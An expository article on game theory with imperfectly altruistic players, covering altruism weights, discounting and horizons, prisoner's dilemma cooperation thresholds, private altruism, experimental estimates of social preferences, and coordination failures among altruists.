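# Game theory with imperfectly altruistic players

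## How altruism and time enter a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Economists use games to study topics such as bargaining, traffic, saving and the upkeep of shared resources.

Most applications of game theory assume that players are narrowly selfish, as Rothe (2021) remarks in *Thou Shalt Love Thy Neighbor as Thyself When Thou Playest*, a survey of ways to add altruism to game-theoretic models. The theory itself requires players' preferences to be consistent, but they need not be selfish. Most people give other people's payoffs some weight, but less than their own. People also differ in how far ahead they look. The weight a player gives to others' payoffs and how far ahead the player looks both affect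 what the player will do, and each can be expressed as a number.

### A small game between selfish players

Ann and Ben share an orchard, and Ann picks first. She can pick carefully and share, which gives each of them 5 baskets of fruit. Or she can grab, which gives her 7 baskets, leaves Ben 1 and spoils 2 in the rush. If Ann grabs, Ben can accept his basket or tip all the fruit into the river, which leaves them both with nothing.

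The baskets are material payoffs, which are what a player gets from the game before counting any concern for others. Utility is what a player tries to maximise. For a selfish player the two are the same, and textbooks often use them interchangeably. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, gives a good reason to distinguish them. Game theorists usually assume they know the players' final preferences, whereas an outside observer often sees only money or profits.

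A strategy is a complete plan for what a player would do in every situation where they might have to act. Ben's strategy includes what he would do if Ann grabbed, even if she never does. A strategy is a best response if it gives the player the highest utility available, given the other players' strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

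With selfish players, the orchard game has two Nash equilibria. In one, Ann grabs and Ben accepts. In the other, Ann shares because Ben plans to tip the fruit if she grabs. Neither player can gain by changing plan alone in this second equilibrium, because Ann would lose her 5 baskets by grabbing and Ben never has to carry out his threat.

The sharing equilibrium looks suspicious, though, because it depends on Ben threatening to refuse if Ann grabs. If she did grab, a selfish Ben would take 1 basket over none. The refinement called subgame perfection rules out such bluffs by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onwards, including points that play never reaches. We can find such an equilibrium here by working backwards. Ben would accept, and Ann knows this, so she grabs.

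The orchard is a simplified variant of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Sobel (2005) points out in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* that selfish players can reach a generous split in a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game, but only if the responder threatens to refuse smaller sums, a threat the responder would not want to carry out.

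### Putting a weight on other people

The simplest way to make Ann care about Ben is to write

utility = own material payoff + α × (sum of the others' material payoffs).

The altruism weight α is 0 for a selfish player, 1 for a perfect altruist, and in between for an imperfect altruist. Sharing now gives Ann a utility of 5 + 5α, and grabbing (if Ben accepts) gives her 7 + α, so once α exceeds 0.5 she shares even if nobody threatens her.

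| Outcome | Baskets (Ann, Ben) | Utilities at α = 0.4 | Utilities at α = 0.6 | Utilities at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann shares | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 8, 8 | 10, 10 |
| Ann grabs, Ben accepts | 7, 1 | 7.4, 3.8 | 7.6, 5.2 | 8, 8 |
| Ann grabs, Ben tips the fruit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At α = 1 each player's utility is simply the total number of baskets. Ann and Ben then rank the outcomes identically, which makes this a common-interest game. The same holds for any number of players and any payoffs: if everyone adds up everyone's payoffs at full weight, everyone gets the same sum. (Sharing an objective does not guarantee reaching it, since players can still fail to coordinate.)

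Using the formula requires choosing the units of the payoffs and whose payoffs count. Because α is a rate of exchange between Ann's good and Ben's, the same α would describe a different degree of altruism if his payoff were measured in kilos and hers in baskets. On the question of who counts, Sobel asks why a subject in a laboratory should care about the other subjects but not about the experimenter, who pays them all. If the experimenter counts too, every payment is a transfer that leaves the total unchanged. Sobel also notes that an altruist might keep the money during the experiment and give it to more deserving people afterwards, in which case experiments make people look more selfish than they are.

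The straight-line form also predicts that an imperfect altruist never gives money away in a pure transfer, because each dollar Ann gives costs her 1 and returns only α. But real people do make such gifts. CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, part of an economics textbook, describes a student called Zoë who wins £200, keeps £140 and gives her flatmate £60. The usual fix is to assume that each extra pound matters less to a person the more they already have. If the benefit of money is its logarithm, Zoë maximises log(own share) + α × log(flatmate's share). She then gives away α pounds for every pound she keeps, so her choice implies α = 60/140, or about 0.43.

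### Converting between notations

Authors define the altruism weight in different ways, so a parameter of 0.5 can mean different things in different papers. Multiplying a player's whole utility by a positive constant changes none of that player's choices, so only the ratio of the weight on others to the weight on oneself matters. Matching this ratio converts a parameter from one definition to another.

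Papers on congestion often give a driver the objective (1 − a) × own cost + a × social cost, where social cost is the sum over all drivers, including this one. The driver's own cost therefore has a total weight of (1 − a) + a = 1, and every other driver's cost has weight a, so a is the same as α.

Other authors add s times total welfare to the player's own payoff. The player's own payoff then has weight 1 + s and each other player's payoff has weight s, so the ratio of the second weight to the first is s/(1 + s). This ratio approaches 1, which is perfect altruism, only as s goes to infinity. Another common method puts weight 1 − b on the player's own payoff and b on the others' payoffs, so perfect altruism is b = 0.5.

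| Objective | Equivalent α | α when the parameter is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| own + α × others | α | 0.50 |
| (1 − a) × own + a × total | a | 0.50 |
| own + s × total | s/(1 + s) | 0.33 |
| (1 − b) × own + b × others | b/(1 − b) | 1.00 |

### Caring about another person's utility

So far Ann has cared about Ben's baskets. She might instead care about Ben's utility, which includes any satisfaction he takes in hers. Jamison thinks this model is more consistent when Ben's happiness pleases Ann, though firms that watch each other's profits probably care only about payoffs.

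The difficulty is the loop. Ann's utility depends on Ben's, which depends on Ann's. One early treatment is Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), which poses it as a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. With equal weights the loop is easy to solve. Suppose n players each put weight a on the utility of every other player. Let x be one player's material payoff and u that player's utility, and let X and U be the sums of payoffs and utilities over the whole group. Then

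u = x + a(U − u), which rearranges to (1 + a)u = x + aU.

Adding this equation up over all n players gives (1 + a)U = X + naU, so

U = X / (1 − a(n − 1)).

Substituting this back into the equation for u leaves each player's utility as a weighted sum of material payoffs alone. The weight on the player's own payoff is proportional to 1 − a(n − 2), and the weight on anyone else's is proportional to a. The effective altruism weight is therefore

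α = a / (1 − a(n − 2)).

For two players the equivalent α is just a, so caring about a partner's utility and caring about a partner's payoff lead to the same choices. In larger groups the choices can differ, because people also care about each other through third parties. Ann cares about Ben directly, and also cares about Carol, who cares about Ben. Three people with a = 0.4 therefore act as if α were 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If one of them receives an extra basket, her utility rises by 2.14 and each of the others' by 1.43. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, find the same effect more generally, and note that one person's wellbeing can depend on that of someone they never deal with directly.

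The solution makes sense only if a(n − 1) is below 1. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, collect examples of what goes wrong when it isn't. If two people each have a utility of 1 plus the other's utility, no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. If each puts a weight of 2 on the other's utility, the equations have a solution, but it is absurd because both become happier when either loses something. A loss of 1 to Ann lowers Ben's utility by 2, which lowers hers by 4 more, and the effects keep growing.

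Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when such a system gives each person a unique utility function over who gets what, and shows that well-behaved systems correspond to dominant-diagonal matrices. In the equal-weight case, this means that the weight of 1 on a player's own utility must exceed the total weight on everyone else's, which is again the condition a(n − 1) < 1. The effective α stays below 1 under exactly the same condition, so people whose mutual concern is well behaved in this sense are always imperfect altruists about payoffs, however many of them there are. Bergstrom also extends the theory to infinitely many people, which matters for chains of generations who care about one another.

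Results can depend on how utility is scaled. Jamison's standard altruist puts weight 0.5 on their own payoff and 0.5 on the partner's utility. This gives α = 1 towards a selfish partner but only α = 0.5 towards a fellow altruist, and Jamison concludes that it takes less altruism to cooperate with an egoist. Jamison's explanation is that a fellow altruist who suffers a loss takes some consolation in the other player's gain. But the finding disappears if own payoff keeps a weight of 1, because in a pair, Ann's effective weight on Ben's payoff then equals her weight on his utility, whatever weight he puts on hers. Jamison's result arises because the scaling also halves the weight an altruistic partner puts on their own payoff.

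Under some conditions, mutual concern alone does not lead players into bad outcomes. Ray and Vohra consider players who affect one another only through such concern, so each player's utility depends on their own action and on other people's utilities. They prove that, under some continuity and stability conditions, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. This holds for hatred as well as love. The theorem does not apply to the orchard, because Ann's grabbing takes fruit from Ben directly.

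### Motives that resemble altruism

A positive α only strengthens Ben's reason to accept the fruit, because accepting gives him 1 + 7α and tipping it gives him 0. But Sobel reports that people in ultimatum experiments do turn down money, especially when the offer is low. Proposers rarely offer less than a fifth, and in typical experiments more than half of them offer between 40 and 50 percent. Spite could explain the refusals (Ben would tip the fruit if his α were below −1/7), but not why people give money away when nobody can refuse it. Economists have therefore turned to other motives.

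Inequality aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt that Sobel reviews, a player puts positive weight on the payoff of someone poorer and negative weight on the payoff of someone richer. If Ben were averse to inequality, he might well prefer nothing for both players to 1 basket for himself and 7 for the other player, whereas an altruist would not.

Warm glow is satisfaction from the act of giving rather than from its results. If sharing gives Ann a glow worth 3 baskets, she shares whether Ben ends up with 5 baskets or with 2. An altruist would care how many baskets Ben gets, and would be just as pleased if a stranger supplied the fruit.

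Reciprocity means returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, model it as a weight on the other player's payoff that rises when that player chooses a nicer strategy and can turn negative when the strategy is nasty. Sobel distinguishes this intrinsic reciprocity from instrumental reciprocity, where a selfish player returns favours only because the relationship will benefit them later.

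### Four ways to have a short horizon

Instrumental reciprocity depends on the future, and a player can fail to take it into account for different reasons. Suppose Ben can give up 1 basket today to plant a tree that yields 3 baskets, once, in five years.

Ben may discount the future. With a discount factor δ, a basket next year is worth δ baskets today, and a basket in five years is worth δ⁵. Ben plants if 3δ⁵ exceeds 1, which requires δ above about 0.80. The same arithmetic applies if Ben is patient but thinks the orchard has only a probability δ of surviving each year. As Rasmusen (2012) explains, discounting by a constant factor is time consistent, so a plan that looks best today still looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

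The game may have a last round. If Ann and Ben lease the orchard and both know that the lease ends in four years, the tree isn't worth planting for its fruit, however patient they are. In the final year they also have no future cooperation to protect, and players who foresee this may change their behaviour well before then.

Suppose instead that Ben retires after four years and Carol takes over the orchard. A selfish Ben leaves the tree unplanted, but a Ben who puts a weight of more than 1/3 on Carol's payoff plants it, provided he does not also discount future payoffs. Sobel gives an example of how a short life can help tell motives apart. A company fires an executive, Paul, who then sabotages its files. An older Paul should be less likely to do this if his aim is to influence how people treat him in future, because he has less to gain, but his age should make no difference if he is simply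 repaying an insult.

Finally, Ben may have limited foresight. He will still be there in five years and would value the fruit in full, but he plans only three years ahead, much as a weak chess player looks only a few moves ahead. Unlike the end of a lease, his planning horizon moves forward with time, but when it reaches the harvest, it is too late to plant for it. Concern for Carol can make up for a short life, but a larger altruism weight does nothing here because Ben leaves the harvest out of his calculation, no matter who would benefit from it.

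### Why weight and horizon belong together

Altruism and patience are hard to study separately because they interact in punishment, which cooperation often depends on. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) lists as an open question whether, in some settings, altruists who discount the future or live short lives miss the best outcome because they cannot commit to punishing defectors.

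Suppose the orchard bears fruit for one more year, and that if Ben tips the fruit now, Ann will share next year instead of grabbing again. A selfish Ben gives up 1 basket now to gain 4 later, which is worth it for any δ above 0.25. With α = 0.3 he also minds what Ann loses, and he needs a δ above 0.91. Now suppose that grabbing would cost both of them their 5 baskets next year. A selfish Ann holds back only if her δ exceeds 0.4, but with α = 0.3 a δ of 0.13 is enough. Altruism makes Ann easier to deter but makes Ben less willing to deter her, and which effect matters more depends on how much each of them values next year.

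In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson find that, outside restrictive special cases, moving people's discount factors and altruism weights closer to the ethically warranted ones does not necessarily make society better off.

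## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, whereas in the orchard game Ann moved first and Ben could respond. If the players meet only once, neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Selfish players then have no reason to cooperate, so this is a good game for seeing what altruism does by itself.

A player's material payoff is T (temptation) for defecting while the other cooperates, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest total. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, and two selfish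 players each get P although both would prefer R.

### The price of cooperating

Suppose Ann has altruism weight α and expects Ben to cooperate. Cooperating gives her a utility of R + αR, and defecting gives her T + αS. She cooperates if

α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

The numerator is what Ann loses by cooperating, and the denominator is what Ben gains. Their ratio, which we can call the temptation threshold, is how much Ann gives up for each unit Ben gains. She cooperates if she values a unit of his payoff at least that much.

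If Ann expects Ben to defect, cooperating gives her S + αT and defecting gives her P + αP. She defects if

α ≤ (P − S) / (T − P).

We can call this the fear threshold, since her loss comes from being exploited. It is again her loss from cooperating divided by Ben's gain. When Ben defects, cooperating lowers her payoff by P − S and raises his from P to T.

Alger and Weibull (2017) derive both conditions in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*. For two players with the same α, the conditions produce four different games.

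| Altruism weight | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Resulting game | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | Defect | Defect | Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect |
| Above temptation, below fear | Cooperate | Defect | Stag hunt | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Above fear, below temptation | Defect | Cooperate | Chicken | One cooperates and the other defects |
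| Above both thresholds | Cooperate | Cooperate | Trivial | Both cooperate |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, so each wants to hunt the stag only if the other does. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Any set of payoffs allows at most one of these two intermediate games. If the potential loss P − S is larger than the temptation T − R, the temptation threshold is lower, and the dilemma first becomes a stag hunt as players gradually become more altruistic. If T − R is larger, it first becomes chicken. If the two are equal, the thresholds coincide and the dilemma turns directly into the trivial game.

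The temptation threshold is below 1 exactly when 2R > T + S, and the fear threshold is below 1 exactly when 2P < T + S. When 2P > T + S, no imperfect altruist cooperates with a defector, and the game has two equilibria even between perfect altruists.

### Two examples

Alger and Weibull give two examples, both with T = 10 and S = 0. In the first, which we'll call the 8–4 game, mutual cooperation pays 8 each and mutual defection pays 4 each. The temptation threshold is 2/8 = 1/4 and the fear threshold is 4/6 = 2/3. In the second, the 6–2 game, mutual cooperation pays 6 each and mutual defection pays 2 each. This swaps the thresholds, so temptation is 4/6 = 2/3 and fear is 2/8 = 1/4. A weight of 0.5 falls between the thresholds in both games.

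| Outcome | Ann's utility in the 8–4 game, α = 0.5 | Ann's utility in the 6–2 game, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 12 | 9 |
| Only Ann cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ann defects | 10 | 10 |
| Both defect | 6 | 3 |

In the 8–4 game, Ann wants to match Ben. Cooperating gives her 12 rather than 10 if he cooperates, and defecting gives her 6 rather than 5 if he defects, so this is a stag hunt. Altruism has made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still one too. Altruism also makes cooperation less risky. Ann cooperates if she thinks Ben will cooperate with probability at least (2 − 3α)/(1 + α), which is 1/3 at α = 0.5. This threshold falls from 1 to 0 as α rises from 1/4 to 2/3.

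In the 6–2 game, Ann wants to do the opposite of Ben. She prefers 10 to 9 if he cooperates and 5 to 3 if he defects, so this is chicken. In each equilibrium without randomising, one player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The total of 10 is much better than the 4 that two selfish players would get, but short of the 12 from mutual cooperation. There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise, cooperating with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α). At α = 0.5 this probability is 2/3 and the expected total is about 10.2. (If the players meet repeatedly, chicken has a further drawback, because a player who prefers to cooperate with a defector can't credibly threaten to punish one by defecting.)

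### When one player cares more than the other

Ann's best reply to a given action depends on her own weight, not Ben's. His weight matters to her only because it helps her predict what he will do. So we can find the equilibria for players with unequal weights by comparing each player's weight with the two thresholds.

*Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) allows the two weights to differ and shows that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when both exceed the temptation threshold. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the 8–4 game when both weights are 0.5, so the paper's description of the altruistic game as selecting mutual cooperation is too strong.

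The table below gives the material payoffs for several pairs, leaving out equilibria in which players randomise.

| Weights (Ann, Ben) | 8–4 game | 6–2 game |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| 0.5, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 10 |
| 0.8, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 8, 8 or 4, 4 | 10, 0 or 0, 10 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 8, 8 | 6, 6 |

Suppose Ann has weight 0.5 and Ben is selfish. In the 6–2 game, Ben defects whatever Ann does. Her utility is then 5 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects, so she cooperates. She receives nothing and Ben receives 10, whereas each would have received 2 if Ann had been selfish too. Her choice is still right by her own standards, because she gives up 2 units to bring him 8 more. In the 8–4 game, she defects against Ben, because cooperating would mean giving up 4 units to bring him only 6 more.

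If Ann is a strong altruist, with weight 0.8, she cooperates in both games whatever Ben does. Knowing this, a moderately altruistic Ben, with weight 0.5, cooperates in the 8–4 game but defects in the 6–2 game. So when both players have weight 0.5, each wants the other to expect cooperation in the 8–4 game, but would gain in the 6–2 game by appearing selfish and sure to defect.

### When weights are private

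In practice Ann rarely knows Ben's weight. Suppose she believes that he will cooperate with probability q. Averaging over his two possible actions, she cooperates if her weight is at least

[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

This cutoff is the payoff Ann expects to lose by cooperating, divided by the payoff she expects Ben to gain. It equals the fear threshold at q = 0 and the temptation threshold at q = 1. In the 8–4 game the cutoff falls as q rises, so Ann needs less altruism to cooperate when she trusts Ben more. In the 6–2 game the cutoff rises with q, so she needs more. At q = 0.5 the cutoff is 3/7, or about 0.43, in both games.

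Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, builds a theory of private altruism on this cutoff. Each player knows their own weight and has a belief about the other's. In equilibrium, players' beliefs about behaviour must be consistent with their beliefs about weights. If Ann expects Ben to cooperate with probability q, then q must equal the probability she gives to Ben's weight being above his cutoff.

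In Hashidate's example, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2. The temptation threshold is 1/3, the fear threshold is 1, and the cutoff is (2 − q)/(2 + q), where q is the share of people expected to cooperate. If everyone knows that weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the share of people with weights above the cutoff is 3q/(2 + q), which equals q only at q = 0 and q = 1. If people expect nobody to cooperate, the cutoff is 1 and essentially nobody does. If they expect everybody to cooperate, the cutoff is 1/3 and everybody does. The payoff matrix and the spread of altruism are the same in both equilibria, and everyone's beliefs are correct.

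The multiple equilibria in this example come from the payoffs, although Hashidate presents private information as creating them by itself. Any two people from this population whose weights lie strictly between the thresholds would be in a stag hunt if they knew each other's weights, so they would still have both equilibria. The example shows that this multiplicity can survive when weights are private.

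The equilibrium in which everyone cooperates is also more robust than the one in which nobody does. If people start out expecting half of the others to cooperate, 60 percent do; if they then expect 60 percent, 69 percent do, and so on towards everyone. The same happens from any starting expectation above zero. This depends on the assumption that nobody has a weight below 1/3. If weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the minority below 1/3 would never cooperate, which would weaken everyone else's reason to cooperate. The share above the cutoff would then be 2q/(2 + q), which is less than q for every positive q. Starting from an expectation of one half, cooperation would fall to 40 percent, then to 33 percent, and eventually to nothing.

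When T − R exceeds P − S, expecting more cooperation raises the altruism weight a player needs to cooperate, so fewer players do, and there is only one symmetric equilibrium. In Hashidate's example, T, R, P and S are 10, 5, 1 and 0, weights are spread evenly between the thresholds of 0.11 and 1, and about 57 percent of players cooperate.

Proposition 3.1, in the part of the paper that treats weights as known, makes a player's cooperation depend on the opponent's weight. Taken literally, it implies that two selfish players cooperate whenever P − S exceeds T − R. This can't be right, because defection is dominant for selfish players in every prisoner's dilemma. The proposition's formula for randomised play applies when both weights lie between the thresholds. The cutoff above does not depend on the proposition, because it comes directly from comparing a player's own utilities.

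### Doubting one's own belief

Ann may also be unsure whether her estimate of q, the probability that Ben cooperates, is reliable. Suppose the payoffs are again 2, 1, 0 and −2, and she gives Ben's payoff a weight of 0.5. Cooperating gives her a utility of 1.5 if Ben cooperates and −1 if he defects, while defecting gives her 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. She therefore cooperates if q is at least 2/3. If her best guess is 0.8, cooperating has an expected utility of 1 and defecting has 0.8, so she cooperates. But if she cautiously acts as though q were 0.6, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.6, so she defects.

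Hashidate models this caution with multiplier preferences, a method from the economics of decisions under a possibly mistaken model. Ann judges each action by a pessimistic version of her belief, and a parameter θ measures her confidence in her original guess. The lower θ is, the further her belief shifts towards the bad outcome. In the standard form, an action that gives utility u if Ben cooperates and v if he defects has the value

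−θ × ln[q × exp(−u/θ) + (1 − q) × exp(−v/θ)].

With q = 0.8 and θ = 5, cooperating is worth 0.89 to Ann and defecting 0.78. At θ = 1, cooperating is worth 0.33 and defecting 0.70. She switches to defection when θ falls below about 2.5, even though neither her altruism nor her best guess has changed. Pessimism lowers the value of cooperating more than the value of defecting here, because the result of cooperating depends more on what Ben does.

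This effect doesn't occur in every prisoner's dilemma. Hashidate's numerical example of doubt uses the payoffs 10, 5, 1 and 0, where a lower q reduces the cutoff, so pessimism about Ben should make Ann more willing to cooperate. Where fear outweighs temptation, the theory predicts that among people with the same altruism and the same estimate of q, those who are more confident in the estimate will cooperate more. An experiment could test this prediction.

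### How altruistic people are

Since the thresholds are prices, the natural way to measure α is to see what people will pay to benefit someone else. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) did this with students in Zurich in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*. In each of two sessions three months apart, the students made 39 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. The cost of helping or hurting the partner varied from choice to choice. The students made another 78 choices after the partner had done something kind or unkind. Of the 174 students who attended both sessions, the researchers excluded 14 whose choices were too inconsistent. They sorted the other 160 into types using a statistical method that doesn't define the types in advance.

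They found that people care more about a partner when the partner has less than they do. Each amount below is α, what a person of that type would pay to raise the partner's payoff by $1.

| Type | Share of students | α when ahead | α when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | 35–40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderate altruists | About 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | About 0 | −0.78 |
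| Average person | – | 0.33 | 0.105 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator comes out ahead, so we should compare the "ahead" weight with the temptation threshold. Cooperating with a defector leaves a player behind, so we should compare the "behind" weight with the fear threshold.

In the 8–4 game, with thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3, strong altruists would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. They would do the same in the 6–2 game, because their weight when ahead, 0.86, is above 2/3 and their weight when behind, 0.19, is below 1/4. Nobody with a single weight could behave like this in the 6–2 game. The lower weight when behind replaces the chicken regime with a stag hunt for strong altruists. Moderate altruists would defect in both games whatever they expected the other player to do. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that many of the 44 to 54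 percent of subjects classified as selfish in other studies they review are really moderate altruists, but both types would defect in these two games.

Strong altruists would still cooperate only if they expected their partners to. In the model that Bruhin and colleagues estimate, a person puts weight w on the partner's payoff and 1 − w on their own. For strong altruists, w is about 0.46 when they earn more than the partner and 0.16 when they earn less. In the 8–4 game, they therefore value cooperating at 8 and defecting at 5.4 if the partner cooperates, but at 1.6 and 4 if the partner defects. They cooperate only if they think the partner will cooperate with a probability of at least 0.48. But no more than 40 percent of the students are strong altruists, and the others defect. So if everyone had correct beliefs and behaved like the average of their type, nobody would cooperate, although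 two strong altruists who recognised each other could.

Real people cooperate more than this. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with eight versions of the game, all with R = 500. In one study, students from Nottingham and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small tasks) each played all eight versions and learned the results only at the end. In another, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played one version each. The table adds the two thresholds and the belief that would make a typical Zurich strong altruist cooperate.

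| T, P, S | Temptation threshold | Fear threshold | Lowest q for a strong altruist | Students cooperating | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 200, 90 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600, 200, 20 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800, 200, 90 | 0.73 | 0.18 | Any | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800, 200, 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
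| 600, 400, 180 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600, 400, 40 | 0.22 | 1.80 | 0.63 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800, 400, 180 | 0.94 | 0.55 | Never | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800, 400, 40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

The Zurich weights, combined with correct beliefs, would allow 35 to 40 percent cooperation in the top three games and none in the other five. The students in Nottingham cooperate at close to this rate in the top three, but about a third of them also cooperate in the other five. The online workers cooperate even more. Some of the gap may come from variation within each type, and some from differences between the groups of people, since older people tend to cooperate more than students.

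The theory does better at ranking the games. The table lists them in order of the altruism needed at q = 0.5, which rises from 0.26 to 0.77, and cooperation among the students mostly falls as it rises. Psychologists and economists have long summarised prisoner's dilemmas by the K-index, k = (R − P)/(T − S). The cutoff at q = 0.5 is (1 − k)/(1 + k). Gächter and colleagues report rank correlations between k and cooperation of 0.90 for the students and about 0.6 for both groups of workers, though with only eight games the correlations for the workers are not statistically significant. These correlations support the altruism model only weakly, because any theory in which people respond to the gains from cooperation would predict much the same ranking.

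An experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, which Hashidate discusses, isolates the temptation threshold better. They held T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1 fixed and raised R from 3 to 6 in steps of 1. The fear threshold stayed at 0.2, while the temptation threshold fell from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.2. Cooperation rose from 23 percent to 34, then 51, then 60 percent.

Gächter and colleagues also asked participants how likely the other person was to cooperate. After controlling for the payoffs, people who were certain of cooperation were 43 to 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate than people who were certain of defection. The link was also positive across the four games with P = 200, two of which would be chicken for altruists with a single intermediate weight. This fits the finding that people care less about a partner who is ahead of them. It might also arise because people who plan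 to cooperate assume others will do the same. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the belief or the plan comes first.

Weights measured by having people divide money predict some of their behaviour elsewhere. Bruhin and colleagues also had their students play trust games, in which a trusted player decides whether to give up money to repay the trust. Personality and demographic data alone explained 6 percent of the variation in who repaid, and adding predictions from the three types raised this to 35 percent. But moderate altruists, and those who dislike having less than the other player, repaid more often than their weights implied.

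People may have another motive that such weights miss. Alger and Weibull define a moralist as someone who gives some weight to what their own material payoff would be if the other player acted as they do. Against a cooperator, a moralist who puts weight κ on this consideration compares R with (1 − κ)T + κP, and so cooperates if κ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). In the 8–4 game this threshold is 1/3, even for someone who puts no weight on the partner's payoff. In *Estimating social preferences and Kantian morality in strategic interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimated both kinds of motive from choices in laboratory social dilemmas. They describe their subjects as two or three types, all of whom combine this moral concern with a dislike of being ahead, being behind, or both. If that is right, some of the cooperation in one-shot games comes from the moral concern, and an altruism weight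 estimated from those games alone would be too high.

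## Altruists who need to coordinate

Greaves and colleagues remark in the 2017 version of their research agenda that altruists who share all their moral and empirical beliefs cannot face a prisoner's dilemma but can face a stag hunt. The claim applies to perfect altruists, because people who favour their own payoffs will rank some outcomes differently from one another.

The first half of the remark is correct. In a prisoner's dilemma, Ann's favourite outcome is to defect alone, which is Ben's least favourite. Players who rank the outcomes identically can't disagree like this, as Tilley (1999) points out in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*.

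Tilley calls this protection tenuous, because a small change in the weights can bring the dilemma back. Suppose T, R, P and S are 39, 20, 19 and 0. Both thresholds from the previous section are then 0.95, so two players with α = 0.9 still defect. They lose little, though, getting a total of 38 instead of 40. Someone with weight α defects only if their own gain exceeds α times the other player's loss, so each defection reduces the pair's total by less than (1 − α) times that loss. The loss from any remaining dilemma therefore approaches zero as α approaches 1. Failures to coordinate, however, can cause large losses even at α = 1.

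To test the second half of the remark, let T, R, P and S be 5, 4, 3 and −1.

| Outcome | Material payoffs | Total (utility of each player at α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 8 |
| One defects | 5, −1 | 4 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 6 |

Selfish players both defect, for a total of 6. Perfect altruists want to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects, so they have two equilibria. They might both cooperate and get 8. But if Ann cooperates and Ben defects because he expects her to defect, they get 4, less than selfish players get.

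This is a stag hunt in the sense of the previous section, but not in the stricter sense of the hunting story. There, a hunter who goes after a hare alone still eats, while the one left waiting for the stag goes hungry, so the hunters would disagree about which of them should be left waiting. Perfect altruists would not disagree about this. The altruists here are in what game theorists call a Hi-Lo game, where both players do best by matching on one option, less well by matching on the other, and worst by failing to match.

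### Problems that altruism creates

Corts (2006) argues in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* that altruism can create coordination problems where selfish players have none. The game above is one example, and Tilley gave an earlier, starker one. In Tilley's game, two players each choose C or D. If they choose the same option, each gets $9. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both choose C, because it pays more whatever the other does, and their total of $18 is the highest possible. Perfect altruists also get $18 in total if they match, but they can't tell whether to match on C or on D, and a mismatch reduces their total to $10.

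How worrying this is depends on what we assume about the players' expectations. Corts uses rationalizability, a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other player that allows only for rationalizable strategies. To find these strategies in a two-player game, we delete every strategy that is never a best response, then repeat with what is left. In the game with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and −1, this deletes cooperation immediately for selfish players but deletes nothing for perfect altruists. Ann can justify cooperating by expecting Ben to cooperate, while Ben can justify defecting by expecting Ann to defect. Both would be wrong, but rationalizability doesn't require beliefs to be correct.

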